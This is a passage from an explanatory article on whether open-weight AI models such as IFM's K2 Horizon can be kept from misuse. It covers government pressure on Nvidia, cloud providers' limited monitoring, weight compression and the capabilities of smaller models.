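But Nvidia needs the American government's permission to export its chips, so it would find it hard to refuse an urgent request from officials to remove a model. The Energy Mag reports that the company has already named possible government limits on open models, and on models from China, as a business risk. Nvidia might therefore agree quickly to remove one plainly dangerous model, partly to avoid broader restrictions.

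### How much hardware needs limit misuse

A large model is harder to use than to download. K2 Horizon's flagship is 758 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and forty minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. But few people own a server like the one IFM tested it on, which has eight Nvidia H200 chips.

They don't have to own one, because cloud companies rent out such servers. Those companies have a chance to prevent misuse where Hugging Face doesn't, because they know who pays for the server and can close the account if someone reports an attack. But they often can't see what a customer is running, and a criminal could use a stolen account or a company that asks few questions. A government or a large criminal group could also buy its own server.

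Compression lets the flagship run on less hardware. On its download page, IFM offers a version that stores most of the weights in one byte each instead of two, which roughly halves the memory needed for them. IFM says this version performs about as well as the original. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the memory needed for the weights to around 190 gigabytes, probably with some loss of quality.

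IFM's smaller models weaken the hardware limit even more. The full weights of the 36-billion-parameter model take up 75 gigabytes, a tenth of the flagship's size, and a compressed version runs on a desktop computer. *K2-Horizon* reports that on every benchmark this model matches or comes within a few points of the 32-billion-parameter model, which isn't far behind the flagship at command-line work.

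If a future K2 flagship learned to attack networks, smaller models trained on much the same data might learn some of that ability. IFM would need to test every size before publishing any of them. If it withheld only the flagship, an attacker could still run a smaller model on their own hardware, where no cloud company could monitor its use.
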